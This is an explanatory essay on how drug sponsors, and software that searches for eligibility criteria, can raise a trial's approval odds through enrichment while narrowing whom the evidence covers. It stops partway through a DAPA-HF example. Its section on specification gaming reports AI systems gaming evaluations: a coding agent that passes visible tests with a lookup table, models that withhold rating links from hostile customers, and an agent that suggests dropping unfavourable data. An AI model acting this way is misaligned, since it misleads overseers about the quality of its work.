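# Optimizing who enters a drug trial: approval odds against evidence that generalizes

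## Drug trials, approval and the optimizer's task

A clinical trial tests a treatment on a limited group of patients so that doctors can decide how to treat a much larger one. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence comes mostly from trials that the company, called the sponsor, designs and pays for. The sponsor also proposes who may take part. That choice affects the result a good deal, and software can now search for the eligibility rules that make success most likely.

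Suppose a sponsor has tested a new heart failure drug on 300 patients, with modest but encouraging results, and holds the hospital records of 200,000 other people with the disease. It gives all of this data to a program and instructs it to find the entry criteria that would give the next, decisive trial the best chance of success. The program estimates how the trial would turn out under thousands of combinations of criteria. The best-scoring combination admits patients under 70 with healthy kidneys, a hospital stay for heart failure in the past six months, steady test results on two visits and a high level of a certain protein in the blood. The sponsor runs the trial, the drug beats placebo, and the FDA approves it. Doctors then have to decide whether to give it to an 80-year-old heart failure patient with bad kidneys and a low level of the protein.

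That sponsor is imaginary, but part of its search already exists. *ClinicalReTrial* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that rewrites a failed trial's protocol (its written plan), including the entry criteria, by deleting, changing or adding items. A separate model, fitted to a dataset of more than 12,000 past trials, predicts each new version's probability of success. The agents' reward is the increase in that prediction. A safety check first removes dangerous changes, but the reward has no term for patients whom a new criterion would exclude.

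Across 60 failed trials, the average predicted probability of success rose from 0.705 to 0.779, and 34 of the 60 crossed the cutoff for a predicted success, at a cost of about 16 cents a trial. These figures show that the search can raise a prediction, but not that it can rescue a trial. The predictor also overestimates success. Even before any rewriting, it gave the trials that had failed for lack of efficacy an average success probability of 0.82. The system resembles the imaginary program but differs from it because it works from protocol text, without patient records.

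### What a pivotal trial measures

The decisive trial in the heart-failure story is a pivotal trial, which means that the application for approval rests chiefly on its results. Pivotal trials are usually run in Phase III of a drug's development, after smaller studies of safety and dose. The trial's protocol lists its eligibility criteria. To enter, a patient must meet all of the inclusion criteria and none of the exclusion criteria.

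Randomization then assigns each eligible patient by chance to either the drug or the control arm, the group that receives a placebo or the existing treatment. With enough patients, the two groups will resemble each other in age, severity and everything else, including characteristics nobody measured. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause, provided that nobody upsets the balance afterwards, for instance by selectively dropping patients.

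The size of the difference is the treatment effect, which statisticians express in several ways. For an outcome on a scale, such as the distance a patient can walk in six minutes, they often divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients vary. If the drug group walks 30 metres further on average and the standard deviation is 100 metres, the effect is 0.3 standard deviations. For events such as death or admission to hospital, they usually use the hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in the drug group divided by the rate in the control group. A hazard ratio of 0.80 means the rate is 20% lower in the drug group, and 1.00 means the rates are the same.

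A hazard ratio doesn't show how common the event was to begin with. In its guidance for sponsors, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), the FDA points out that cutting mortality from 10% to 5% is the same relative effect as cutting it from 1% to 0.5%, but spares ten times as many people. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask for both the absolute and the relative effect for yes-or-no outcomes like death in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current reporting standard for randomized trials.

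A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large. The usual limit is 5%, split evenly between differences that favour the drug and differences that go against it, so a drug that does nothing will show a significant benefit in about 250 of 10,000 trials. Power is the probability that a trial finds a significant effect when a true effect of a given size exists. A trial needs about 175 patients in each arm to have 80% power, a common target, to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Sponsors can increase power by recruiting more patients or, as the heart-failure program did, try to increase it by choosing which patients to recruit.

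Klein, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials*, write the goal of a conventional trial as an optimization problem. In slightly simplified notation:

maximize P(positive result | τ > 0), subject to P(positive result | τ ≤ 0) ≤ ε

Here τ is the drug's average effect and ε is the false-positive rate that the regulator will tolerate. The designer tries to make a positive result as likely as possible if the drug works, while keeping it rare if the drug does not. According to Klein and colleagues, the designer can usually vary the inclusion and exclusion criteria and the share of patients who go to each arm. A design's score depends only on the positive result, not on how much patients gain from the drug once it is on the market or which of them gain.

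The heart-failure program was given a fairly ordinary instruction. Klein and colleagues observe that sponsors already often design trials to maximize the chance of approval, and they count this among the major reasons trial patients differ from the patients who later take the drug.

An approved drug comes with a label that states whom it is indicated for and what the trials showed. A positive pivotal trial does not guarantee approval, since the FDA also weighs harms and the quality of the study, but one such trial is now more often enough. The agency used to expect two. In February 2026, two FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial would now normally be enough if other evidence supports it, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from a related disease. A Clinical Supply Leader column, *The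 "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, still described this as the FDA's standard on December 3, 2026. Practice had been moving that way for years. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one.

An inert drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of succeeding by luck in a single trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance (0.025 × 0.025) of succeeding in two. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but think it matters less now that researchers know more about how drugs act. They also expect reviewers to examine a single trial more closely, and they list inclusion and exclusion criteria among the things that make a trial credible. They argue that two poor trials are no safeguard, which also applies to patient selection, since two trials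 with the same entry criteria leave out the same people. Still, under the one-trial default, a single choice of cohort can shape most of the evidence in an application. For a sponsor, the chance of a positive pivotal trial is then close to the approval odds, meaning the probability that a given trial design leads to approval.

### Trial population and target population

A positive result raises two questions. The first is whether the drug caused the difference in these patients. A trial has internal validity if it gives good grounds for answering yes. The second is whether the drug would do the same in other patients, in other hospitals, alongside other medicines. This is the question of external validity, or generalizability. The distinction depends on the difference between the trial population, the patients whom the investigators randomized, and the target population, the patients who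 would receive the drug after approval. In the heart-failure story, the target population probably includes the 80-year-old.

Randomization protects internal validity but can do very little for external validity, because it only assigns patients to arms after the entry criteria have selected them. A larger trial with the same criteria doesn't help much either, since it gives a more precise estimate for the same kind of patient.

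Warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors have prescribed for almost 70 years, shows how trial results can fail to generalize. The right dose varies a great deal between patients, and a wrong one can do serious harm. Researchers have developed formulas for choosing the dose and tested them in randomized trials, but Klein and colleagues note that those trials enrolled mainly White and Asian patients. Genetic differences that affect the response to warfarin make the results less applicable to many other populations, yet clinical guidelines still rest largely on these trials. This problem can arise even when the randomization is sound, because the trial participants differ from the patients the guidelines cover.

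The reporting rules give the two kinds of validity rather unequal space. The 30-item checklist that Hopewell and colleagues explain has separate entries for generating the random sequence, concealing it from the staff who enroll patients, and blinding (keeping people unaware of who received what). Generalizability had its own item until the 2025 revision folded it into the item on a trial's limitations. This difference is easy to overinterpret, since the checklist governs reporting and leaves trial design to investigators. But a reader who wants to know whether a result applies to the 80-year-old will mostly have to work it out from the eligibility criteria and the table of patients' characteristics.

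### Enrichment

Choosing patients to make a drug's effect easier to detect is a long-accepted practice called enrichment. By the FDA's definition, a sponsor enriches a trial when it plans in advance to pick patients by some characteristic, of whatever kind, that makes a drug effect, if there is one, more likely to show up than among unselected patients. The agency distinguishes three kinds of enrichment, and the criteria in the heart-failure story include all three.

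Variability-reducing enrichment selects patients whose measurements, symptoms or adherence to treatment vary little apart from any effect of the drug. Requiring steady test results on two visits serves this purpose. Prognostic enrichment selects patients who are likely to have the outcome event or get worse whatever the treatment, such as people recently hospitalized for heart failure. Predictive enrichment selects patients who are more likely to respond to the drug than others with the same condition, as the protein test would if the drug acts through that protein. Patients with the characteristic are marker-positive, and those without it are marker-negative.

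Each kind of enrichment is legitimate and can raise a trial's power. If a drug works only in marker-positive patients, a trial that enrolls everyone may miss the benefit and will expose many people to side effects from a drug that can't help them. The FDA presents enrichment as a way to make drug development more efficient and to match treatments to the patients who will benefit.

Enrichment is prospective by definition, and the sponsor normally fixes the criteria before the trial starts. For that reason, the FDA considers the conclusions generally sound "for the population actually studied". But the agency does not accept an analysis that drops patients who turned out, after randomization, to take their pills irregularly. These patients are unlikely to be a random sample, and how faithfully people take their pills is linked to how they fare, even when the pills are placebos.

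The FDA's main concern about enrichment is generalizability. It advises sponsors to consider whether doctors could use the same criteria to find the right patients in practice, and whether the drug might also help patients who don't meet them. It also warns that some ways of reducing variability leave too little information about the elderly and about patients who have several illnesses or take several medicines.

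### Specification gaming

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

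The same thing happens with far more capable systems. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with one set of tests to work against and another kept hidden. The hidden tests added no requirements and only combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. One task was to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. In one run, an agent produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked candidates by their visible score, so it kept the lookup program over the real compiler.

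Goodhart's law is the general pattern: once a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure.

Outright fakes like that one were rare in the experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that agents much more often wrote parts that worked under the conditions of the visible tests but failed when a user would need them to work together. This is closer to the drug trial, where the effect in the chosen patients may be real.

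A closer parallel is an experiment in which a language model could game its evaluation by choosing who rated it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the model's developers or users did not intend it. In one of their eight settings, a model handles customer service and is told to give customers a link for rating its performance when the conversation ends. The researchers measured whether it left out the link more often for belligerent customers than for friendly ones. A model that does this can get a high average from honest ratings because the customers likely to rate it badly never receive the link. Every frontier model in the study gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Explicitly telling the models to avoid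 the exploit reduced the overall rate of gaming but did not eliminate it.

Selection can also happen after the results are known. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on a company's users. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended removing the readings from unfavorable days, a form of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it yields a significant result). In drug trials, the rule against dropping patients after randomization exists to prevent this kind of selection.

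The heart-failure program breaks no such rule. Its criteria were set before the first patient enrolled, and the patients are real and were randomly assigned to their arms. Whether its choice counts as gaming depends on whose intention matters, since the sponsor may have wanted exactly what it asked for. Either way, the thesis to be tested is that a cohort can be valid, lawful and likely to win approval, and still answer the wrong question.

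## How choosing patients raises the chance of a positive trial

The heart-failure program's entry criteria can raise the trial's power only by changing a few quantities in the standard power calculation. Predictive enrichment increases the drug's average effect, prognostic enrichment increases the number of deaths or other events, and variability-reducing enrichment narrows the spread of patients' results. What doctors can infer about patients outside the trial depends on which quantity changed.

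### The power calculation

A trial only estimates a drug's effect, and the standard error measures how far the estimate tends to stray from the truth by chance. With n patients per arm and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between the arms is σ√(2/n). The difference is significant at the usual 5% limit if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. An estimate falls more than 1.28 standard errors below the true effect only 10% of the time. So for a 90% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Solving for n gives the number of patients needed per arm:

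n = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

Here d is the average effect divided by the standard deviation. Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen (2017), in *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*, give this formula for enriched trials whose outcome is measured on a scale, and note that it is the same formula used for any randomized trial. Enrichment changes the required number of patients only by changing d. Because the formula squares d, doubling d cuts that number to a quarter.

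### Predictive enrichment

Suppose 30% of patients with a disease belong to group A, in whom a drug has an effect of 0.5 standard deviations (SD). The other 70% belong to group B, in whom the effect is 0.1 SD. A blood test tells the groups apart. The average effect across all patients is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22 SD.

A sponsor that enrolls only group A needs 2 × 3.24² / 0.5², or 84 patients per arm, for 90% power. If it enrolls 84 per arm from the whole population, the average effect of 0.22 SD is only 1.4 standard errors, and power drops to about 30%. To reach 90% power without selection, it needs 2 × 3.24² / 0.22², or about 434 patients per arm.

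| Trial | Patients randomized | Patients screened | Average effect | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only, 84 per arm | 168 | about 560 | 0.50 SD | about 90% |
| Everyone, 84 per arm | 168 | 168 | 0.22 SD | about 30% |
| Everyone, 434 per arm | 868 | 868 | 0.22 SD | about 90% |

With 168 patients, the sponsor can therefore triple its chance of a positive result just by restricting enrollment to group A. Only three patients in ten belong to that group, so finding 168 of them means testing about 168 / 0.3 = 560 people. That is still fewer than the 868 an unselected trial would have to enroll.

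Richard Simon and Aboubakar Maitournam worked out the general form of this saving in 2004. When one divides the required size of the unselected trial by that of the enriched trial, the constants cancel and only the effects remain. In the example the ratio is (0.5 / 0.22)², or about 5.2, which is also 434 divided by 84. For any marker,

n(unselected) / n(enriched) = [δ₊ / (kδ₊ + (1 − k)δ₋)]²

where k is the share of patients who are marker-positive, δ₊ is the effect in them and δ₋ is the effect in marker-negative patients. The expression under the line is simply the average effect.

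If the drug does nothing for marker-negative patients, the ratio becomes 1/k². In the FDA's example, 25% of patients have the marker, and an unselected trial would need 16 times as many participants as an enriched one. The saving shrinks quickly if marker-negative patients also respond. If group B got half of group A's effect (0.25 SD), the ratio would fall to 2.4, and an unselected trial would need only about 400 patients in all, while the enriched trial would have to screen 560. Whenever marker-negative patients get at least half the effect, an enriched trial has to screen more people than an unselected one would enroll, however common the marker is.

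Enrichment saves the most when the excluded patients have the least to gain from the drug, which is a large part of why it is often a good design for patients as well as sponsors.

These figures assume a perfect test. If the blood test classifies only 90% of each group correctly, about a fifth of the patients who test positive will belong to group B. The average effect among those enrolled then falls to 0.42 SD, and the power of the 168-patient trial drops from 90% to about 77%. Restoring 90% power requires enrolling 121 patients per arm and screening about 710. Simon (2007), in *Re-Examination of Study Designs for Early Clinical Trials of Molecularly Targeted Drugs*, considers an equally accurate test for a marker found in one patient in ten. If marker-negative patients get half the effect, the enriched trial has to screen three times as many people as the unselected one.

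Trastuzumab is the standard example of successful patient selection. The drug binds to HER2, a receptor that about a quarter of breast cancers produce in excess, and its main trials in metastatic disease enrolled only patients with such tumors. Simon calculates that 234 patients per arm gave 90% power to detect a rise in one-year survival from 67% to 80.5%. If the sponsor had enrolled patients regardless of HER2 status and only the HER2-positive quarter had benefited, the average rise would have been about 3.4 percentage points, and the trial would have needed 4,025 patients per arm.

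Selection also improved trastuzumab's balance of benefit and risk. The drug can damage the heart. It lengthened median survival by about five months among HER2-positive patients, but the FDA estimates that the gain in an unselected population would have been less than two months. The agency thinks it might have found approval hard to justify with so small a gain and a risk of heart damage. Predictive enrichment can therefore raise approval odds both by making the benefit easier to detect and by making it large enough to outweigh the harms.

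The lung cancer drug gefitinib failed in two trials with 2,130 unselected patients. About 10% of such patients have mutations in the gene for EGFR, the drug's target. Simon calculates that if the drug increased one-year survival by 20%, but only in patients with these mutations, an unselected trial would need 12,806 patients per arm, while a trial limited to patients with the mutations would need 138.

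From the trial in group A, doctors can expect an effect of about 0.5 SD in similar patients, but they learn nothing about group B. The result would be the same whether the drug helped group B just as much, did nothing for them or harmed them. The 868-patient trial would include group B, but a separate analysis of those patients would have only about a 23% chance of detecting their 0.1 SD effect. A trial designed to detect it would need 2,100 patients per arm, 25 times as many as the trial that led to approval.

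Tu and Renfro (2024), in *Latest Developments in "Adaptive Enrichment" Clinical Trial Designs in Oncology*, add that an enriched trial cannot test whether its marker predicts response, because it has no marker-negative patients for comparison. The investigators have to assume beforehand that it does. After the trastuzumab trials, some laboratory work suggested that the drug might also act on certain tumors without excess HER2. It took a separate randomized trial, which found no effect in patients with low HER2, to show that the original selection was sound.

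Many markers also have no natural cutoff. The level of the protein in the heart-failure example varies continuously, so someone has to decide what counts as high. Tu and Renfro warn that a badly chosen cutoff can leave a trial underpowered. The choice of cutoff also determines which patients end up without evidence.

Patients excluded from a trial sometimes respond to the drug too. The FDA describes a combination of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine for heart failure that had shown no overall benefit in racially mixed trials. Researchers reanalyzed the data and found an apparent benefit in black patients. The sponsor then ran a successful trial in 1,050 self-identified black patients, and the agency approved the drug for that group only. The earlier data had also suggested a modest effect in white patients, perhaps a third as large, but establishing it would have taken a trial of 16,000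 people.

### Prognostic enrichment

When the outcome is an event such as death, a trial's power depends mainly on how many events occur. Antoniou and colleagues give the number required for 90% power as 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)², where ln HR is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. A trial of a drug that halves the death rate therefore needs about 88 deaths across both arms. With prognostic enrichment, investigators still need the same number of events but can follow fewer patients to observe them.

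In the FDA's example of a drug that halves mortality, a sponsor that can find high-risk patients needs a tenth as many patients as one that enrolls low-risk patients. If mortality falls from 10% to 5%, the average risk across the two arms is 7.5%, so 88 deaths require about 1,200 patients. If it falls from 1% to 0.5%, the average is 0.75%, and the same 88 deaths require about 12,000.

The relative effect could plausibly be similar in low-risk patients, because a drug that blocks half of whatever process leads to death should prevent about half of the deaths whether the process is common or rare. The absolute effect would be smaller, since doctors would have to treat 200 of the low-risk patients to prevent one death, compared with 20 of the high-risk patients. Side effects need not become rarer as the risk of death falls, so a drug that is clearly worth taking for the patients in the trial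 may not be worth taking for patients at lower risk.

Even a drug's relative effect can depend on how sick the patients are. Researchers first tested enalapril, a heart failure drug, in 253 very ill patients. Of those on placebo, 44% died within six months, and the drug reduced mortality by 40%. Later trials enrolled patients with milder disease, whose event rate on placebo was about 15% a year, and then people with no symptoms, whose rate was about 5%. These trials needed 2,000 to 4,000 patients each, and investigators had to count hospital admissions and other events along with deaths. The FDA notes that the relative effect was also larger in the sicker patients. Severity was therefore a predictive marker as well as a prognostic one, and a doctor who applied the 40% figure to a patient with mild heart failure would have overestimated the benefit.

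The enalapril researchers learned this by later studying people at lower risk. Statins, which lower cholesterol, were also tested first in patients with heart disease and very high cholesterol, and later in a trial of 17,802 people whose cholesterol was considered normal. According to the FDA, development often proceeds in this order when the first trial succeeds. However, the later trials cost more, and the sponsor may already have its approval by then.

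### Reducing variability

The remaining way to increase d is to shrink the standard deviation. In the earlier walking-test example (a gain of 30 metres, or 0.3 SD), a trial needs 234 patients per arm for 90% power. If enrolling only patients with steady results on two visits lowers the standard deviation from 100 metres to 80, the effect becomes 0.375 SD and the trial needs only 150 patients per arm.

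The drug still adds 30 metres. That gain should carry over to patients with less steady results if they respond equally well, which the trial cannot show. The effect of 0.375 standard deviations applies only to groups of patients as alike as those in the trial. Anyone who compares drugs by their effects in standard deviations will rate this one more highly after the selection, even though the gain in metres is the same.

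Sponsors can also select patients based on what happens during a run-in, a period before randomization when everyone gets the same treatment. Run-ins often test adherence. Patients who don't take the drug can't respond to it. If they make up a third of the drug arm, an effect of 0.3 SD shrinks to 0.2 SD, and the trial needs 525 patients per arm instead of 234. Much of the gain from selecting for adherence comes from a larger average difference between the arms, although the FDA classifies such selection as variability-reducing.

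In the Veterans Administration trials of blood pressure drugs in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the investigators gave candidates placebo tablets containing riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce. They randomized only patients whose urine glowed at two consecutive visits. The Physicians' Health Study relied on self-reports during an 18-week run-in before randomization. About a third of the doctors screened reported poor adherence and were not randomized. Among those randomized, adherence was 90% over five years, which the FDA credits with greatly increasing the study's power. Such a trial measures how well the drug works in people who take it reliably, and most groups of patients are probably less reliable than the doctors who passed. A run-in that uses the active drug can also remove patients who tolerate the drug badly, and so hide some of its harms.

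### Whether run-ins enlarge the measured effect

Trials of drugs for depression, anxiety and similar conditions often use a placebo lead-in. Every patient takes a placebo for a week or two, usually without knowing it, and the investigators drop those who improve. They do this because symptoms fluctuate and people tend to enter trials when theirs are bad, so some will get better whatever they take, leaving the drug little room to help. *Placebo effects in randomized trials of pharmacological and neurostimulation interventions* (2024), a review of meta-analyses on mental disorders, gives this rationale some support by citing three in which drugs were less likely to outperform placebo as the placebo response rose.

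But placebo lead-ins do not seem to give sponsors the larger difference between drug and placebo that they want. Scott, Sharpe and colleagues (2022), in *Association of single-blind placebo run-in periods with the placebo response*, collected 347 antidepressant trials, half of which used a lead-in, and could compare outcomes in 189. Patients on placebo improved less in trials with a lead-in (1.05 SD, against 1.15 without), as intended, but so did patients on the drug (1.42 against 1.55). The difference between drug and placebo was 0.33 SD with a lead-in and 0.34 without.

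A likely explanation is that people who improve on placebo would also have done well on the drug, so removing them lowers the average improvement in both arms. Scott and colleagues conclude that antidepressant trials should stop using lead-ins, which cost money, usually involve deceiving patients and may make the results less general. *Placebo and nocebo effects in gambling disorder pharmacological trials* (2024) recommends the same for gambling disorder trials, but on much thinner evidence. Seven of its 18 trials had a lead-in, and the placebo response in those was not significantly smaller than in the others.

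Other comparisons have found larger effects in trials with run-ins. *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* cites an earlier review in which antidepressants for children were 15% more effective in trials with a run-in. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2022) matched heart disease prevention trials that had run-ins, most of which would have screened for adherence or tolerance, to similar trials without them. The drugs reduced the risk of cardiovascular events by 17% in the run-in trials and by 12% in the others. That difference could be due to chance, since the ratio of the two relative risks was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.01). Run-ins did not significantly reduce the number of patients lost to follow-up.

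The trials in all of these comparisons also differed in other ways, and the cardiovascular figures don't rule out that selecting patients modestly increases the treatment effect. The antidepressant evidence is the most direct, and it suggests that a sponsor can exclude many patients without gaining statistical power.

### Testing only apparent responders

A sponsor can also select patients by their response to the drug. In a randomized withdrawal trial, everyone first takes the drug openly. The investigators then randomly assign the patients who appear to have responded either to continue or to switch to placebo. If those on placebo get worse, the drug was probably helping. The FDA treats this as predictive enrichment, with the initial response as the marker.

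Such trials can be very small. A withdrawal trial of 28 patients already taking nifedipine supported its approval as the first drug for vasospastic angina, a form of chest pain. Five of the 15 who switched to placebo had to leave the trial early, compared with none of the 13 who stayed on the drug. A trial of sodium oxybate for cataplexy (sudden loss of muscle control) included 55 long-term users. Over two weeks, the median number of attacks rose by 21 among those switched to placebo and did not change among the rest.

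A withdrawal trial tests whether people who seem to do well on a drug should keep taking it, which is a narrower question than the usual trial answers. The result is useful to a doctor whose patient has already started the drug, but it gives little help in deciding who should start, because no test identifies the responders in advance. Simon, writing about cancer drugs, argues that the design cannot serve as a Phase III trial at all, since it does not compare giving the drug with not giving it. The FDA has accepted withdrawal trials as evidence for approval, mostly for conditions whose symptoms return soon after treatment stops. Cancer drugs seldom have such quick, reversible effects, which may partly explain the disagreement.

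A trial that selects responders will still fail if the drug harms them. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave such patients one of two drugs known to suppress the extra beats, then randomized only those whose extra beats fell by at least 70%. The drugs more than doubled mortality. The FDA regards this as a success for the design. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in the patients enrolled, as doctors hoped, so nobody could blame the result on a failure to suppress them.

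### Success rates with and without biomarker selection

Drug programs that choose patients by a biomarker (a measurable trait such as a mutation or a protein level) succeed more often on average, as we would expect if selection raises power. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used a commercial database to follow drug programs from 2005 to 2015. Programs that selected patients by biomarker had a 10.3% chance of getting from Phase I to approval, compared with 5.5% for the others. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives a more recent baseline, an average of 6.7% for all new Phase I drugs in the decade to 2023.

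Most of that gap arose before the pivotal trial. From Phase III to approval, the rates were 60.2% with biomarkers and 59.0% without. Comparing these overall rates is misleading because the two groups had different mixes of diseases. Cancer drugs fail more often than most, and they made up 77 of the 123 biomarker programs at that stage but only 1,159 of the 7,409 others. Among cancer drugs alone, the rates were 63.6% with biomarkers and 33.6% without. Outside cancer, they were about 54% with biomarkers and 64% without, though only 46 of those programs used biomarkers.

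Newer industry figures show a much smaller advantage in cancer. *Clinical Success Is No Longer One Number* (Dimakakos, Smietana and colleagues, 2026), a sponsored article by staff of the analytics company Intelligencia AI, covers more than 11,000 cancer programs. About 41% of biomarker-driven programs got from Phase III to an application for approval, compared with 38% of the others. Tumor type mattered far more. Within breast cancer, the share of Phase III programs that won approval ranged from 12% for triple-negative tumors to 67% for those with low HER2.

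*Does biomarker use in oncology improve clinical trial failure risk?* (2021) followed 745 drugs for four cancers and found that those with biomarkers reached approval at nearly five times the rate of those without. Even exploratory biomarkers, which nobody had yet validated, were associated with success. The study cites this as a reason to use them early. It could equally be that well-funded programs with a good understanding of their drug tend to measure biomarkers and would have done better anyway.

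These comparisons cannot show what would happen to a given program if its sponsor added a biomarker criterion. Sponsors mostly select by biomarker when they already know what a drug acts on and which patients have the target, and such a drug has better prospects under any trial design. Sometimes they find the marker in Phase II data that were already promising before any selection. *Drug Development in Non-Oncogene-Addicted Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) reports a cumulative success rate of 62% for biomarker-targeted lung cancer drugs, compared with 19% for the industry as a whole. It finds that selecting patients by target has not brought a similar benefit in tumors that are not driven by a single mutation.

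Similarly, the overall advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues widened their definition to include trials that were still evaluating a new biomarker. They suggest that such trials may be more likely to fail, and the arithmetic of groups A and B gives one possible reason. If a marker is unrelated to response, the treatment effect is the same in marker-positive and marker-negative patients, the efficiency ratio is 1, and the sponsor has paid for screening without gaining any power.

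## How software searches for a cohort, and which errors it exploits

A sponsor often doesn't know in advance which markers predict response. Software can look for them in data that the sponsor already holds. A program like the one in the heart-failure story works in five steps:

1. It takes in data on patients from earlier trials or health records, including any biomarkers.
2. It fits a model to the data. Some models predict an outcome, such as a patient's death or a trial's success. Others estimate a heterogeneous treatment effect, meaning an effect that differs between kinds of patients.
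3. It gives each candidate cohort a score, such as a predicted probability of success or a hazard ratio.
4. It searches combinations of entry rules for the best score. Twenty yes-or-no rules allow about a million combinations, so many programs try only the more promising ones.
5. It writes out the winning rules as eligibility criteria.

A cohort can score well because the drug works especially well in those patients, or because the data or the model is wrong about them. The score looks the same in both cases. The more cohorts the program tries, the more likely it is to find an error that raises the score.

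Four kinds of software do some or all of this work, and not all of them aim at a successful trial.

| Kind of software | What it produces | Basis of its score |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-success predictor | Probability that a trial succeeds | Accuracy on past trials or, inside a search, predicted success |
| Treatment-effect model | Estimated benefit for each kind of patient | The designer's choice, such as a larger effect or more eligible patients |
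| Adaptive enrichment | Rules for enrolling the rest of a trial | Often fewer patients for the same power |
| Language model that drafts criteria | Text of new or revised criteria | Likeness to criteria that real trials used |

### Scoring a protocol by its text

ClinicalReTrial, which rewrites failed protocols, optimizes most directly for success. Its edits include adding a biomarker criterion. To find out which edits help, Xing and colleagues compare the average predicted success of protocols with and without each edit. If there are fewer than 1,000 combinations of edits, the program tries them all. Otherwise it adds edits one at a time and keeps only the eight best protocols at each stage. It also records which kinds of edit raised predicted success in earlier trials and writes more of them for the next one.

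That record could steer the agents toward flaws in the predictor. Xing and colleagues argue that the safety check, which every edit must first pass, prevents this. But an edit can be safe for patients and still raise the prediction only because of a flaw in the predictor.

Such quirks are likely, because a predictor of this kind learns which protocols tend to accompany success. Doane (2025), in *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, built one from registry descriptions of past trials. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, it ranks the successful one higher about 74% of the time. Doane notes that the predictor has no direct information on how well the drug did in earlier trials. If experienced sponsors favour a certain criterion and also run better trials, the predictor will rate protocols with that criterion higher, but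 adding it to another company's protocol won't make that trial more likely to succeed.

Even measuring a predictor's accuracy is difficult, because trial results often become public long before a registry posts them. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set up a recurring contest that scores predictions only on trials whose results were not yet public. To check their automatic filter, they searched for early results from 50 trials that had passed it, spending up to four hours on each. They found none for 49 of the trials and, for the other, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. In their first evaluations, published in April 2026, simple statistical models did about as well as large language models and sometimes better, though newer language models may improve on this.

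Neither Doane's model nor the CT Open contest involves a search over eligibility criteria, but a sponsor could run one and use any such predictor to score the candidate protocols. The predictor's accuracy on ordinary trials would then be only partly reassuring, because the search favours protocols with unusually high predictions, and some of those predictions will be mistakes.

Language models that write criteria are usually judged on how closely they match what investigators wrote. *POET* (Das, Kero and colleagues, 2026) removed single criteria from real trials and asked GPT-4.1 to supply them. When the model was told the kind of criterion, such as a laboratory value, its first suggestion averaged 1.39 out of 3 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.54 without the hint. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) gave models a trial's original criteria and the document that amended them,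 and asked for the revised version. The best models averaged about 3 out of 4, the score for "largely equivalent" to what the investigators adopted.

Neither system estimates a drug's effect or a trial's chance of success, so neither optimizes for success. But customary exclusions can raise a trial's score under POET, which measures likeness. Ro and Abbasi-Asl cite a finding that the share of cardiovascular trials excluding people with chronic kidney disease rose from 66% to 79% over twenty years. A model that restored the usual kidney criterion would score well, and the criterion would exclude the 80-year-old in the heart-failure story. RECITE can instead favor looser criteria, because it follows whatever evidence its users supply. Ro and Abbasi-Asl also used it to search the literature for advice on loosening criteria, and it matched five publications to trials in 44 cases.

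### Estimating who benefits

Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran much of the imaginary program's search on the records of real heart failure patients in *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. They started from DAPA-HF, a trial which randomized 4,744 patients to dapagliflozin or placebo. Over a median of about 18 months, 11.6% of patients on the drug died, compared with 13.9% on placebo (hazard ratio 0.83).

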